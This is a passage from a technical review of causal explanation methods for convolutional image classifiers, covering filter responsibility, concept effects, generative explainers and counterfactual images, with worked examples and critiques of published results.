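*Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Debbi, 2021) applies Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causes to the filters behind a particular prediction. Debbi's method, CexCNN, first gives each filter a degree of responsibility, as Carloni summarises it. It then projects these values back onto the image and returns the regions with the highest totals. Debbi calls a region's total its blame, a term Chockler and Halpern had used for the average responsibility one would expect when unsure of the facts.

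The projection relies on class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. These methods multiply each feature map by a weight for its filter, add up the results and enlarge the sum to the size of the image. For example, suppose a filter with a weight of 1/2 has an activation of 4 in the top-left corner, and another with a weight of 1 has an activation of 2 in the bottom-right corner. Both corners then score 2. The heat map combines how much a filter matters with how strongly it responds at each place, but calculating it doesn't test whether covering either corner would change the label.

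Debbi also used the scores to compress networks by pruning low-scoring filters. This is sensible, but a low score doesn't always mean that the network can do without a filter.

### Two filters that back each other up

Suppose that a network labels a photograph "dog" with a score of 0.90, and an experimenter switches off two of its filters, A and B:

| Filters switched off | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
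| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.10 |

Testing one filter at a time suggests that neither A nor B matters. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a later paper on detecting manipulated images, uses this test. It defines a filter as causal if removing it alone lowers the prediction's probability from P to P′, and it measures the filter's importance as P − P′. For A and B, the difference is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so both count as non-causal. A third filter whose removal lowers the probability to 0.88 would count as causal and rank above them. An engineer who pruned the "non-causal" filters would delete both A and B, and the network would no longer predict the label.

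Responsibility corrects this. Once B is off, switching off A lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10. One other filter had to change first, so k = 1 and A's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. B's responsibility is also 1/2, as it was for both the mark and the shadow on the X-ray.

Such pairs are hard to find. A layer with 512 filters has 512 single removals but 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples, so an exact search quickly becomes impractical. A program could save time by discarding filters that fail the single-removal test and computing responsibility only for the rest, but it would miss A and B.

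Some apparent back-ups are due to the softmax function. In a classifier with two classes, a lead of 10 before softmax gives a probability of 0.99995. If removing a filter cuts the lead to 6, the probability is still 0.9975, even though the filter contributed a lot. Measuring the score before softmax avoids this problem, but it does not help when two filters really can replace each other.

### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

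Responsibility counts how many other filters must change, but ignores how far the score falls. If switching off both A and B lowered the score only to 0.60, the label would still be "dog" and each would have a responsibility of 0. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, object to responsibility on these grounds, and to CexCNN because it tests only whether filters are necessary. Their method gives a set of filters S two scores, where p is the original probability of the label:

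- **Necessity:** E_N(S) = (p − p without S) / p
- **Sufficiency:** E_S(S) = (p with only S) / p

SUNY uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the credit among the filters in a set. A filter's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the filters one at a time. SUNY estimates this average from a sample of orders.

In a layer that contains only A and B, we can compare the back-ups above with partners, two filters that are both needed, so that removing either lowers the score to 0.10:

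| Measure for each filter | Back-ups | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when removed alone | 0 | 0.80 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Necessity of the filter alone | 0 | 0.89 |
| Sufficiency of the filter alone | 1 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value for necessity | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Shapley value for sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The scores for single filters clearly separate the two cases, but the Shapley values do not. If SUNY used every filter in a layer, each filter's Shapley values for necessity and sufficiency would be identical, because removing a set of filters is the same intervention as keeping only the others, and the Shapley value gives both equal weight.

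In practice they differ, because SUNY computes them only for shortlists of the filters with the highest individual scores and gives every other filter 0. It chooses the shortlist for necessity by testing filters one at a time, so in a large layer that shortlist would probably leave out A and B, although the shortlist for sufficiency might include them.

Xuan and colleagues tested SUNY on three CNNs, using the validation images that each network classified correctly from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One version of SUNY switches off filters, and the other masks the image regions to which the filters respond. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better:

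| Explainer | ImageNet: VGG16 | ImageNet: Inception-v3 | ImageNet: ResNet50 | CUB: VGG16 | CUB: Inception-v3 | CUB: ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY, regions | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.707 | 0.652 | 0.608 |
| SUNY, filters | 0.537 | 0.531 | 0.553 | 0.701 | 0.648 | 0.593 |
| RISE | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.702 | 0.631 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.552 |
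| CexCNN | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.516 |

CexCNN scored below Grad-CAM, which is not presented as a causal method, in all six comparisons. It did better on other measures, and in three of the six comparisons it placed more of its heat map inside the box around the object than Grad-CAM did. SUNY's region version came first throughout, though often by a small margin. The paper claims near-uniform superiority even though SUNY's filter version did worse than RISE on ResNet50 with both image sets.

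Insertion and deletion alter pixels, so they test the heat map directly and the filter scores behind it only indirectly. They may also favour a method that itself masks regions. I therefore wouldn't conclude from these results that filters are the wrong place to intervene.

### Cutting connections instead of filters

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervene on the weights that connect one layer to the next. Their method starts from a class and works backward:

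1. Take a set of images of the class, and cut the connections from one node (a filter or neuron) in the last hidden layer to the output for that class.
2. Record how the score before softmax changes for each image.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average change differs from zero, with a significance level of 0.05.
4. Call the node critical if the score falls significantly, and harmful if it rises significantly.
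5. Move back one layer and repeat, this time cutting only the connections that lead to critical nodes.

The result is a graph of the paths that support the class. The method explains the classification of a single image by combining the critical nodes' responses to that image. For example, when ResNet18 misclassified a white wolf as a malamute, the method highlighted the animal's body and the top of its head.

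In a layer of 512 nodes with no effect, about 26 would pass the t-test at the 0.05 level by chance, and with enough images even a tiny effect is statistically significant. The method also cuts off one node at a time, so it misses pairs of nodes that can fully replace each other. Because step 5 follows only the critical nodes, missing a pair near the output can also make the method miss the earlier filters that feed it.

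Ahmad and colleagues tested LeNet on handwritten digits (MNIST), and ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and a small ConvNeXt on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned the last four for CIFAR-10. To check the graphs, they weakened connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, over 1,000 runs. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run, so the choice of intervention made little difference. The explanations also changed less than those of other methods when the researchers added noise to the images, which may be partly because all images of a class share the same graph by design. On ImageNet, the method's scores on IROF, a measure of faithfulness, were only comparable to those of the other methods.

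The most direct evidence comes from masking the critical neurons. For ten ImageNet classes, masking fewer than 20% of them sharply reduced accuracy on the class, and even half of them made up at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. The plot has no curve for masking an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the critical ones. Ahmad and colleagues also report that masking harmful neurons can correct wrong predictions without retraining.

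### "Causal" methods from 2024 to 2026

A network may have learned several cues and still rely mainly on one. Choi, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Cascading Class Activation Mapping*, try to reveal the others with a method called CasCAM. It makes a heat map, dims the highlighted parts of the images, trains a new network on the dimmed images, and repeats. With the default settings, one round dims an image to about 74% of its intensity where the heat map is brightest, so a cue fades gradually. Finally, CasCAM averages the maps from all rounds, giving the early ones more weight.

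Choi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, each with the word "Cat" or "Dog" printed on it. Their main measure, the pointing game, is how often the hottest point of the map falls on the animal. CasCAM scored 89.24%, FullGrad 59.61% and Grad-CAM 42.29%. On 1,728 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, CasCAM scored 75.98%.

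These figures do not show that CasCAM explains the original classifier better. The printed word reveals the answer, so the classifier may well have relied on it, and if it did, a faithful map should point to the word. Grad-CAM's maps could therefore be more accurate despite their low score. From the second round onward, CasCAM's maps describe other networks, trained on images in which the word was fainter. Choi and colleagues say that a clinician could trust nine out of ten such maps to show where the model focused, but a test of whether the map points at the animal does not establish this. CasCAM is better suited to auditing training images for cues that a network could learn.

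The 89.24% also comes from the best of 23 configurations. The paper reports that CasCAM beat its rivals in all of them, but also that it did not beat them without a threshold on the heat map.

*Unified graph-based framework for visual explainability in convolutional neural networks* (Azam, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) builds its Causal Relational Attribution Graph (C-RAG) from a Grad-CAM map and an Integrated Gradients map, without intervening on filters or connections. The algorithm divides each map into four quadrants. For every pair of quadrants, it multiplies the two quadrants' values within each map, averages the products, and adds the averages from the two maps. If the sum is positive, it draws an edge between the quadrants.

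Suppose the Grad-CAM map has a value of 0.8 throughout one quadrant and 0.5 throughout another. Their product is 0.4 whether the network combines the two quadrants or uses each independently. The product is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which quadrant influences the other. The edges measure whether both quadrants are bright in the map, so "causal" is a misleading name for them.

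C-RAG may still produce useful heat maps. On ImageNet, it had the best score in pixel flipping, a test similar to deletion, for ResNet18, VGG19 and DenseNet201. In ROAD, another test that removes pixels, it was the best of the four methods for ResNet18 and the worst for the other two networks. Azam and colleagues say C-RAG's explanations are the most stable for ResNet18, but Grad-CAM has a slightly better value in their table (0.1310 against 0.1321, where lower is better).

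*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) presents TRACER, a method that lies between these approaches. It masks parts of the input, records how every layer responds, and merges neighbouring layers with very similar responses into one "causal node". These are real interventions, but on the input, so they show only that the masked pixels affect a layer. Finding out which of the layer's changes matter for the label requires changing the layer itself.

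### What a filter score tells a person

Narendra and colleagues found that filters 15, 11 and 20 matter most in the first convolutional layer of VGG19, and filters 8, 55 and 10 matter least. This ranking could help an engineer shrink the network, but a doctor can't use it because the filters are identified only by number. Ahmad and colleagues likewise say that their graphs are for experts who debug models, and that non-experts may not be able to interpret them.

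A heat map adds only a coarse location. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells for a standard 224 × 224 image, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Even a precise location would not show whether the filter responds to the colour, texture or shape of what is there.

Xuan and colleagues' bird images show how people interpret the regions that a map highlights. For kingfishers, the sufficiency maps highlighted the head and neck, which the species share. The necessity maps highlighted a belted belly when VGG16 predicted "belted kingfisher" and a red one when it predicted "ringed kingfisher". In one photograph of a belted kingfisher, the red on the belly was easy to see, and the network chose the wrong species. The red is a plausible explanation for the error, but the researchers supplied that concept themselves. Recolouring the belly would test the explanation.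 Other methods try to extract such concepts from the network's activations.

People seem to find graded responsibility natural. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged how responsible each player was for a team's result in a game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these ratings better than a simple but-for test did. This suggests that a score of 1/2 for a back-up filter would make sense to people, provided they knew what the filter detects.

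### Is it still the same classifier?

Removing a filter produces a different network, but every other equation stays the same, so the result still shows how the original parts work together. If the experimenter then retrains the network, the other equations change too, and a new filter may take over the missing one's job. The experiment then shows whether such a network could manage without the filter, but no longer whether the original network used it. The traditional ablation test and CasCAM's later rounds both have this limitation.

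A harder problem is choosing what to replace the filter's output with. Zero, the natural choice, is not always neutral. If a filter's output is usually around 5, the later layers may never have received a 0 from it during training, and the label may change because the input is unfamiliar. The same problem arises when choosing masking values for pixels. Experimenters can instead use the filter's average output, its output on another image, or a weaker version of its normal output. Ahmad and colleagues got stable results with weakened connections, which is reassuring, at least for their method.

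Even "switching off" a filter can mean different things. SUNY sets the filter's weights to zero, but many filters also add a constant, called a bias, to their output. If the bias stays, the feature map has the same value everywhere, and that value may not be zero. A program that keeps the bias could therefore compute a different score for removing the same filter than one that also sets the bias to zero.

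### Why outputs are not enough

To switch off a filter, an experimenter needs a copy of the network that she can modify, or an owner who is willing to run the modified version. Gradients can't replace this experiment because they describe only the effects of slight changes. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores could use just one of the methods above, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' average effect of an input, and would need a great many queries to estimate it without derivatives. CasCAM requires the training images as well as white-box access.

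No choice of queries can get around this limit. Suppose one filter in a network feeds the next layer with a weight of 1, and a second network is identical except that it has two copies of that filter, each with a weight of 1/2. The two networks give the same output for every image. Yet switching off the filter in the first network removes its whole contribution, while switching off one copy in the second removes only half. An inspector who can only submit scans would get the same answers from both networks, even after erasing the corner mark, so she could not tell which one the hospital uses.

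## Which visible features change the prediction?

A heat map that highlights a kingfisher's belly does not show whether the network responds to its colour, markings or outline. Several research groups have therefore built explainers that change a feature a person can name, such as the colour of the belly, and record the effect on the label, usually averaged over many images. Researchers call such features concepts. A concept is harder to change than a pixel because no single number in the image file stands for "red belly", so the explainer first needs a way to represent the concept and change it.

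### Concepts from the network's own activations

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, looked for concepts inside the CNN. They used autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a simpler code and then rebuild it. The input was the feature maps at one layer of the CNN. Training penalised an autoencoder for rebuilding the maps inaccurately, for changing the CNN's output when the rebuilt maps replaced the originals, and for producing codes too cluttered for a person to interpret. It penalised changes to the output much more heavily than inaccurate rebuilding, so the code could drop details that the CNN did not use.

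The researchers placed three or four autoencoders at different depths, ran images through the CNN, and randomly set each map in the codes to zero with probability 0.1. They then reduced each map to one variable, high or low, and fitted a Bayesian network. This is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on other variables, here those in the previous layer.

Harradon and colleagues used the graph to calculate how much the probability of an output changes when a variable is fixed instead of left alone. For VGG16 trained on images of pedestrians, a map that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet had 0.0007. They inferred these descriptions by looking at the images with the most similar maps. The paper doesn't describe what the map with the largest effect, 0.175, responds to. It also doesn't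 report how often the Bayesian network agrees with the CNN, which is a serious gap because such a model can represent a CNN poorly, as Narendra and colleagues' model did for ResNet32.

### A generator with two kinds of factor

O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, leave the classifier's layers alone and learn a separate description of the images:

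1. An encoder reduces an image X to a few numbers, called latent factors.
2. A generator turns the factors back into an image.
3. The classifier assigns class probabilities Y to the generated image.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and generator so that one group of factors, α, has a large influence on Y, while α and a second group, β, together reproduce the images well.

The training objective is to maximise

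I(α; Y) + λ · D

where D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones and λ sets its weight. The first term is the mutual information between α and Y, the average of log [p(α, Y) / (p(α) p(Y))]. It measures how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. If α tells us nothing about a label, it is 0. If α settles a label that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", it is one bit.

Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. In the hospital example, the corner mark carries about 0.28 bits of information about the lung classifier's output, although the mark has no effect on that output. A causal version, called information flow, replaces p(Y | α) with p(Y | do(α)). The probability of "pneumonia" is the same whether someone adds or erases the mark, so the information flow is 0.

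The two measures are equal in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model because α and β are independent and nothing else in the model influences α. Observing α therefore gives no information about β, so p(Y | α) equals p(Y | do(α)). This doesn't hold in the hospital, where seeing the mark gives some information about the disease.

Measuring the α factors as a group matters when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose two independent factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" only when they match. Fixing either one leaves the share of "yes" labels at 50%, so each has an average effect of 0, but together they give one full bit of information about the label.

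To choose the number of factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start with only β factors and add more until the generated images stop improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time until the influence of α stops growing. For a CNN that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing the α factor opened and closed the loops that turn a 3 into an 8, while the β factors controlled style, such as thickness and slant.

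They also tested a CNN that sorts small pictures of clothes into T-shirts, dresses and coats. Replacing an α factor with a random value clearly reduced the CNN's accuracy, while replacing a β factor barely changed it. This check is meaningful because the objective doesn't penalise β for influencing the label.

The result can depend on λ. For a simple classifier that requires two conditions at once, a small λ made both α factors point in nearly the same direction, and a larger λ separated them. The method needs gradients, so it requires grey-box access, despite the paper's title.

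### The causal concept effect

A learned factor has no name until somebody looks at what it does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from a concept that already has one. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), they define

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over everything else that varies between images.

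Their motivating example is a "bicycle" classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars often appear together. With invented numbers for 1,000 photographs, it could look like this:

| Photographs | Number with a car | Number without a car | Score with a car | Score without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bicycle | 400 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Without a bicycle | 100 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

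The average score is (400 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.15) / 500 = 0.79 for photographs with a car and (100 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.10) / 500 = 0.26 for the rest, a plain difference of 0.53. If an experimenter puts a car into all 1,000 photographs, the average is 0.55, and if she removes every car, it is 0.50, so the causal concept effect is only 0.05. The plain difference overstates how much the classifier relies on cars, mostly because photographs with cars usually contain bicycles as well.

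Adding or removing a car realistically is difficult, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that takes the concept as an input. They estimated the concept's effect on the prediction in two ways, by comparing pairs of generated images that differ only in the concept and by encoding a real image and flipping its concept. To check both estimates, they built images in which they could change the concept exactly. One set shows horizontal or vertical bars, where the concept is colour, and the other shows bathrooms or showers, where it is a pasted object.

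| Concept, and its share of each class in training | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited images | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
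| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The generated pairs always came close to the true effect, while the plain difference was always too large. The edited images were much less reliable, and in the third row they missed almost the whole effect. This is unfortunate because only the edited images can explain a classifier's predictions on a particular set of real images, such as the ones it got wrong.

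The true effect was not known for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates for blonde hair with estimates from edits by StarGAN, another image generator, and found good agreement. This is weaker evidence than the results for the bars, because two generators can make the same mistake.

### StylEx

CaCE can only measure concepts that someone has already thought of. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), finds the features first, and people then name them. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2's generator has many internal controls, called style coordinates, and adjusting one of them often changes only one visible feature.

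An ordinary GAN may leave out details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore adds an encoder, so that the generator can rebuild a given image, and uses the classifier during training without changing it. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image as an input, and training penalizes the generator if the classifier responds differently to the rebuilt image.

A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that move images towards a class, such as "dog":

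1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. Move each coordinate up and down in every image, and record the change in the "dog" score before softmax.
3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise, which is an estimate of an average causal effect.
5. Remove the images whose score rose by more than a set threshold, and repeat with the rest.

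Because of the last step, later rounds can find features that matter in images the earlier rounds did not explain. For a single image, StylEx can rank the coordinates by their individual effects or add them one by one until the label changes.

Changing at most ten coordinates flipped the label for 94% of faces in a perceived-age classifier, 91% of leaves in a plant-disease classifier and 67% of images in a wild-cat classifier. In a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, changing at most ten flipped only 25% of labels, and flipping 94% took 40. Leaving the classifier out of training hardly changed the share of labels flipped for faces, but reduced it to 58% for leaves, 19% for wild cats and, on retinal scans, from 100% to 0%.

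### A causal model of the concepts themselves

These methods treat features as separate controls, but features also influence one another. Age affects hair colour, for example. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines the classifier and an image generator with a structural causal model of the concepts. Its main measure is the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that changing a concept would have changed the label, given the image and the label it received.

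Suppose the classifier labels a woman in a photograph "young". To find out whether it would have called her old if she had been old, the explainer works as follows:

1. It sets the concept "young" to 0 and keeps the concepts that age does not influence.
2. It uses the causal model to calculate how likely she would then be to have grey hair, glasses, both or neither.
3. It generates an image for each combination and runs the classifier on it.
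4. It adds up the probabilities of the combinations that the classifier labels "old".

For one woman, the classifier still returned "young" for the aged image without grey hair or glasses, but "old" for the three aged images with grey hair, glasses or both. Those three had a combined probability of 0.121, which is the probability of sufficiency. Treating the concepts as independent gives 0, because ageing her then adds neither grey hair nor glasses.

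Bjøru and colleagues tested the framework on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with StarGAN as the generator. They explained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for "young" and one for "attractive". Among people labelled "young", adding grey hair changed the label in 32% of cases, and adding glasses changed it in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label more often for men (58%) than for women (18%). But the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality than the others, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the changes.

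Bjøru and colleagues also compared the framework with TCAV, which finds a direction in the network's activations that represents a concept and counts how often moving slightly in that direction raises the class score. Arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for women labelled "not attractive", but adding them changed the label for only 3% of the young women in that group. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may have inflated the TCAV score, but the two methods also measure different things. The class score can rise slightly on nearly every image while the label changes on very few.

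The causal model is the hardest part to justify. Bjøru and colleagues used data and a language model to choose its arrows, and then had to choose its equations. Even for grey hair, which depends only on age and gender in their model, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules, and the data do not determine how common each one is. The framework can keep every possibility that fits the data and return a range. For young women without makeup whom the second classifier labelled "not attractive", the probability that makeup would change the label was between 0.401 and 0.442. Assuming that the concepts were independent gave 0.353, which is below this range.

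These ranges are narrow, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that a range can run from 0 to 1 for rare cases. In such cases, two causal models that fit the data equally well could give opposite explanations. Bjøru and colleagues' experiments are a proof of concept and include no case with a known answer, such as Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars.

Two papers focus on how concepts combine. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) erases concepts to find every minimal set that matters for a prediction. This should help with concepts that back each other up, which have no effect when erased separately but do when erased together. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Shah, 2026) uses causal effects as a training objective. Under this objective, irrelevant concepts should have effects near zero, relevant ones should be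 enough to reconstruct the output, and the effects of separate concepts should add up to the total. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with concepts that back each other up, because their separate effects add up to zero while their joint effect is not zero.

### Independent factors can still be mixtures

The causal measure used by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues requires independent factors, but independence does not guarantee that each factor controls only one feature. Suppose an object's size s and colour c are independent and standard normal. Then u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A generator controlled by u and v can produce the same images with the same frequencies, but changing u changes both size and colour.

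Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that fit the same images equally well, so images alone cannot show which factors are the right ones. In the more than 12,000 models they trained, settings and random starting points affected the results more than the choice of method did.

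The extra information from the classifier's output helps separate α from β, but it does not generally separate the α factors from one another. Replacing two of them with mixtures like u and v changes neither their joint mutual information with Y nor the images the generator can produce, so both terms of the objective stay the same. Moving a mixed factor changes the label but does not show which feature was responsible.

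Features in real images are often correlated. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a generator with independent controls for height and foot length would produce too many tall people with tiny feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that, under certain conditions, a model with independent factors can match correlated data only by mixing the true features. In one experiment, they trained 180 models on pictures in which an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle, and even the model with the best separation score mixed the two. A few labelled examples were enough to correct a trained model, so people who want separate controls probably have to supply some labels.

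### Changing one feature and leaving the rest

Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that one concept can be changed while all others stay the same, which they note is false for concepts that exclude each other. When concepts influence each other, the effect of changing one is ambiguous. For example, the effect of age may or may not include the effect of the grey hair that comes with it. Bjøru and colleagues point out that if the causal model lists every visible sign of age separately, age has no effect of its own. An explainer therefore has to specify which other features may change along with the one being tested.

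A generator can also change features other than the intended one. StarGAN represents age only as "young" or "old", so when it adds glasses to someone who is nearly old, it may also make the person look younger. The label could then change because of the person's apparent age rather than the glasses. Bjøru and colleagues assumed that this effect was negligible and checked the edits by looking at samples.

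*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes a more careful check. The researchers generated grids of faces that varied in features such as hair length and skin tone, and had people annotate the faces. They then compared the outputs of two gender classifiers with these annotations, so they did not have to assume that the generator had changed the faces as intended. The bias they found this way differed from the bias found using ordinary photographs.

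### Whether the name fits

The evidence that people can name StylEx's features is fairly good. In one test, participants saw examples of a change and correctly picked out another example of it 92–98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other participants described changes in one to four words. For every coordinate but one, all the descriptions had a word in common, and everyone used "glasses" for the strongest feature in the age classifier. But the instructions asked for the most prominent change, so people would still name a coordinate "glasses" if it also slightly aged the skin.

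The hospital could make the same mistake. If its mobile X-ray machine prints a mark and also produces blurrier scans, a generator may learn one control that adds both the mark and the blur. Someone who sees the "M" appear would naturally call the control "the mark", even if the classifier responds only to the blur.

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of concepts. A language model lists the concepts in an image, a second program outlines each one, and a third removes it and fills in the gap. OCCAM then records how far the classifier's confidence falls and combines the results across images. It needs only black-box access to the classifier. For ResNet50, the largest fall in confidence per image averaged 94%, compared with 84% for a white-box method.

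Large falls are not always informative. In an example for the class "macaw", the strongest concepts included "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw", which shows little more than that the prediction depends on the bird. For volleyball images, OCCAM identified "youth" as a core concept for SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. But OCCAM can remove "youth" only by cutting out a region, presumably part of a player, so the result does not show that SigLIP responds to age.

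## How would the image have to change for the prediction to change?

Concept methods mostly describe how a classifier behaves across many images. A doctor looking at a single scan labeled "healthy" may instead want to know what would have to change in that scan for the classifier to label it "pneumonia". One way to answer is with a counterfactual image, an edited version of the scan that the classifier labels differently. A program searches for the edit, so nobody has to name a feature in advance.

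### Three aims that conflict

Let x be the original image, f the classifier and y′ the label the user asks about. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x′ is the edited image and d measures the distance between two images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give a version with a third condition, x′ ∈ M, where M is the set of realistic images. Nobody can write down M exactly, so most programs approximate it with an image generator trained on real pictures.

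These aims can conflict. The nearest image with a new label lies just across the classifier's decision boundary, where that label scores only slightly higher than the original and a little noise may reverse the prediction. A larger lead for the new label requires an image further from the original. Realism also increases the distance, since a believable tumour changes the tissue around it. Realism can also conflict with changing the label. If half of a printed "M" is enough to make the hospital's classifier return "pneumonia", a generator trained only on real scans may complete the letter or erase it.

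Programs have to trade off staying close to the original image against reaching the output the user asked about. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a common formula for this, in which the program minimises d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y′). Here d measures how far the changed image x′ is from the original x, d′ measures how far the network's output f(x′) is from the requested output y′, and λ sets the weight given to d′. If λ is too small, the program returns an image very close to the original that the network still gives the old label.

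### Why the nearest image may explain nothing

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 50,176 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The sum of the products is the lead of "healthy" over "pneumonia", and for one scan it is 1.9. Two edits would change the label:

| Edit | Fall in the lead | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1/255, one grey level | 1.97 | 0.88 | 197 |
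| A patch of 20 × 20 pixels by 0.5 each | 2.00 | 10 | 200 |

People would notice only the second edit. The first is much smaller by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), but the two are about equal by Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes). Researchers call an invisible edit like the first an adversarial perturbation. It meets the first two aims by changing the label and staying close to the original, but a doctor who compares the two scans sees no difference.

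Browne and Swift point out that searching for counterfactual explanations is formally the same problem as searching for adversarial examples. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions such as refused loans, had suggested that a distance measure favouring changes to few variables would separate the two. Browne and Swift reply that this is not enough, because other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel often makes a network misclassify an image. The changed pixel is easy to see, but it doesn't explain why the label changed, because a single pixel means almost nothing to a viewer, unlike the variables in a loan application, which all mean something to the applicant.

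Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples and counterfactuals can be told apart. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual does not. If an edit turns a handwritten 6 into a real 5 and the classifier returns "5", the classification is correct. An adversarial example also doesn't have to be as close as possible to the original image. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires someone to know the correct label of the edited image, and for a scan with a faint new shadow even a radiologist may not know it.

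Freiesleben also describes Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. If so, the perturbation accurately reflects what the classifier uses, but people cannot interpret it. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes two practical solutions, which are to explain only classifiers trained to resist such attacks or to restrict the edits with a generator. Most researchers have chosen generators, but they differ in where they apply the generator and in what else they use to guide the edit.

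### CECAS: steering away from spurious features

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, start from an adversarial attack and try to make it meaningful. Their method, CECAS, aims to leave spurious features alone, meaning features that go with the label in the data without causing it. It works as follows:

1. A separate network splits the classifier's internal representation of an image into causal factors C and spurious factors S, in much the same way as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues separated α from β.
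2. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from S alone.
3. The attack changes the image in small steps that reduce L + α · L_S. The first term, L, is small when the classifier returns the new label. The penalty L_S grows when the edit changes the auxiliary classifier's output, and α (here just a number) sets its weight.
4. Before each evaluation, a diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again, which filters out much of the invisible pattern an attack would otherwise produce. Diffusion models are generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step.
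5. A second attack, with a penalty on the total change, marks the region that needs editing. CECAS restores the rest of the original image and blends the two.

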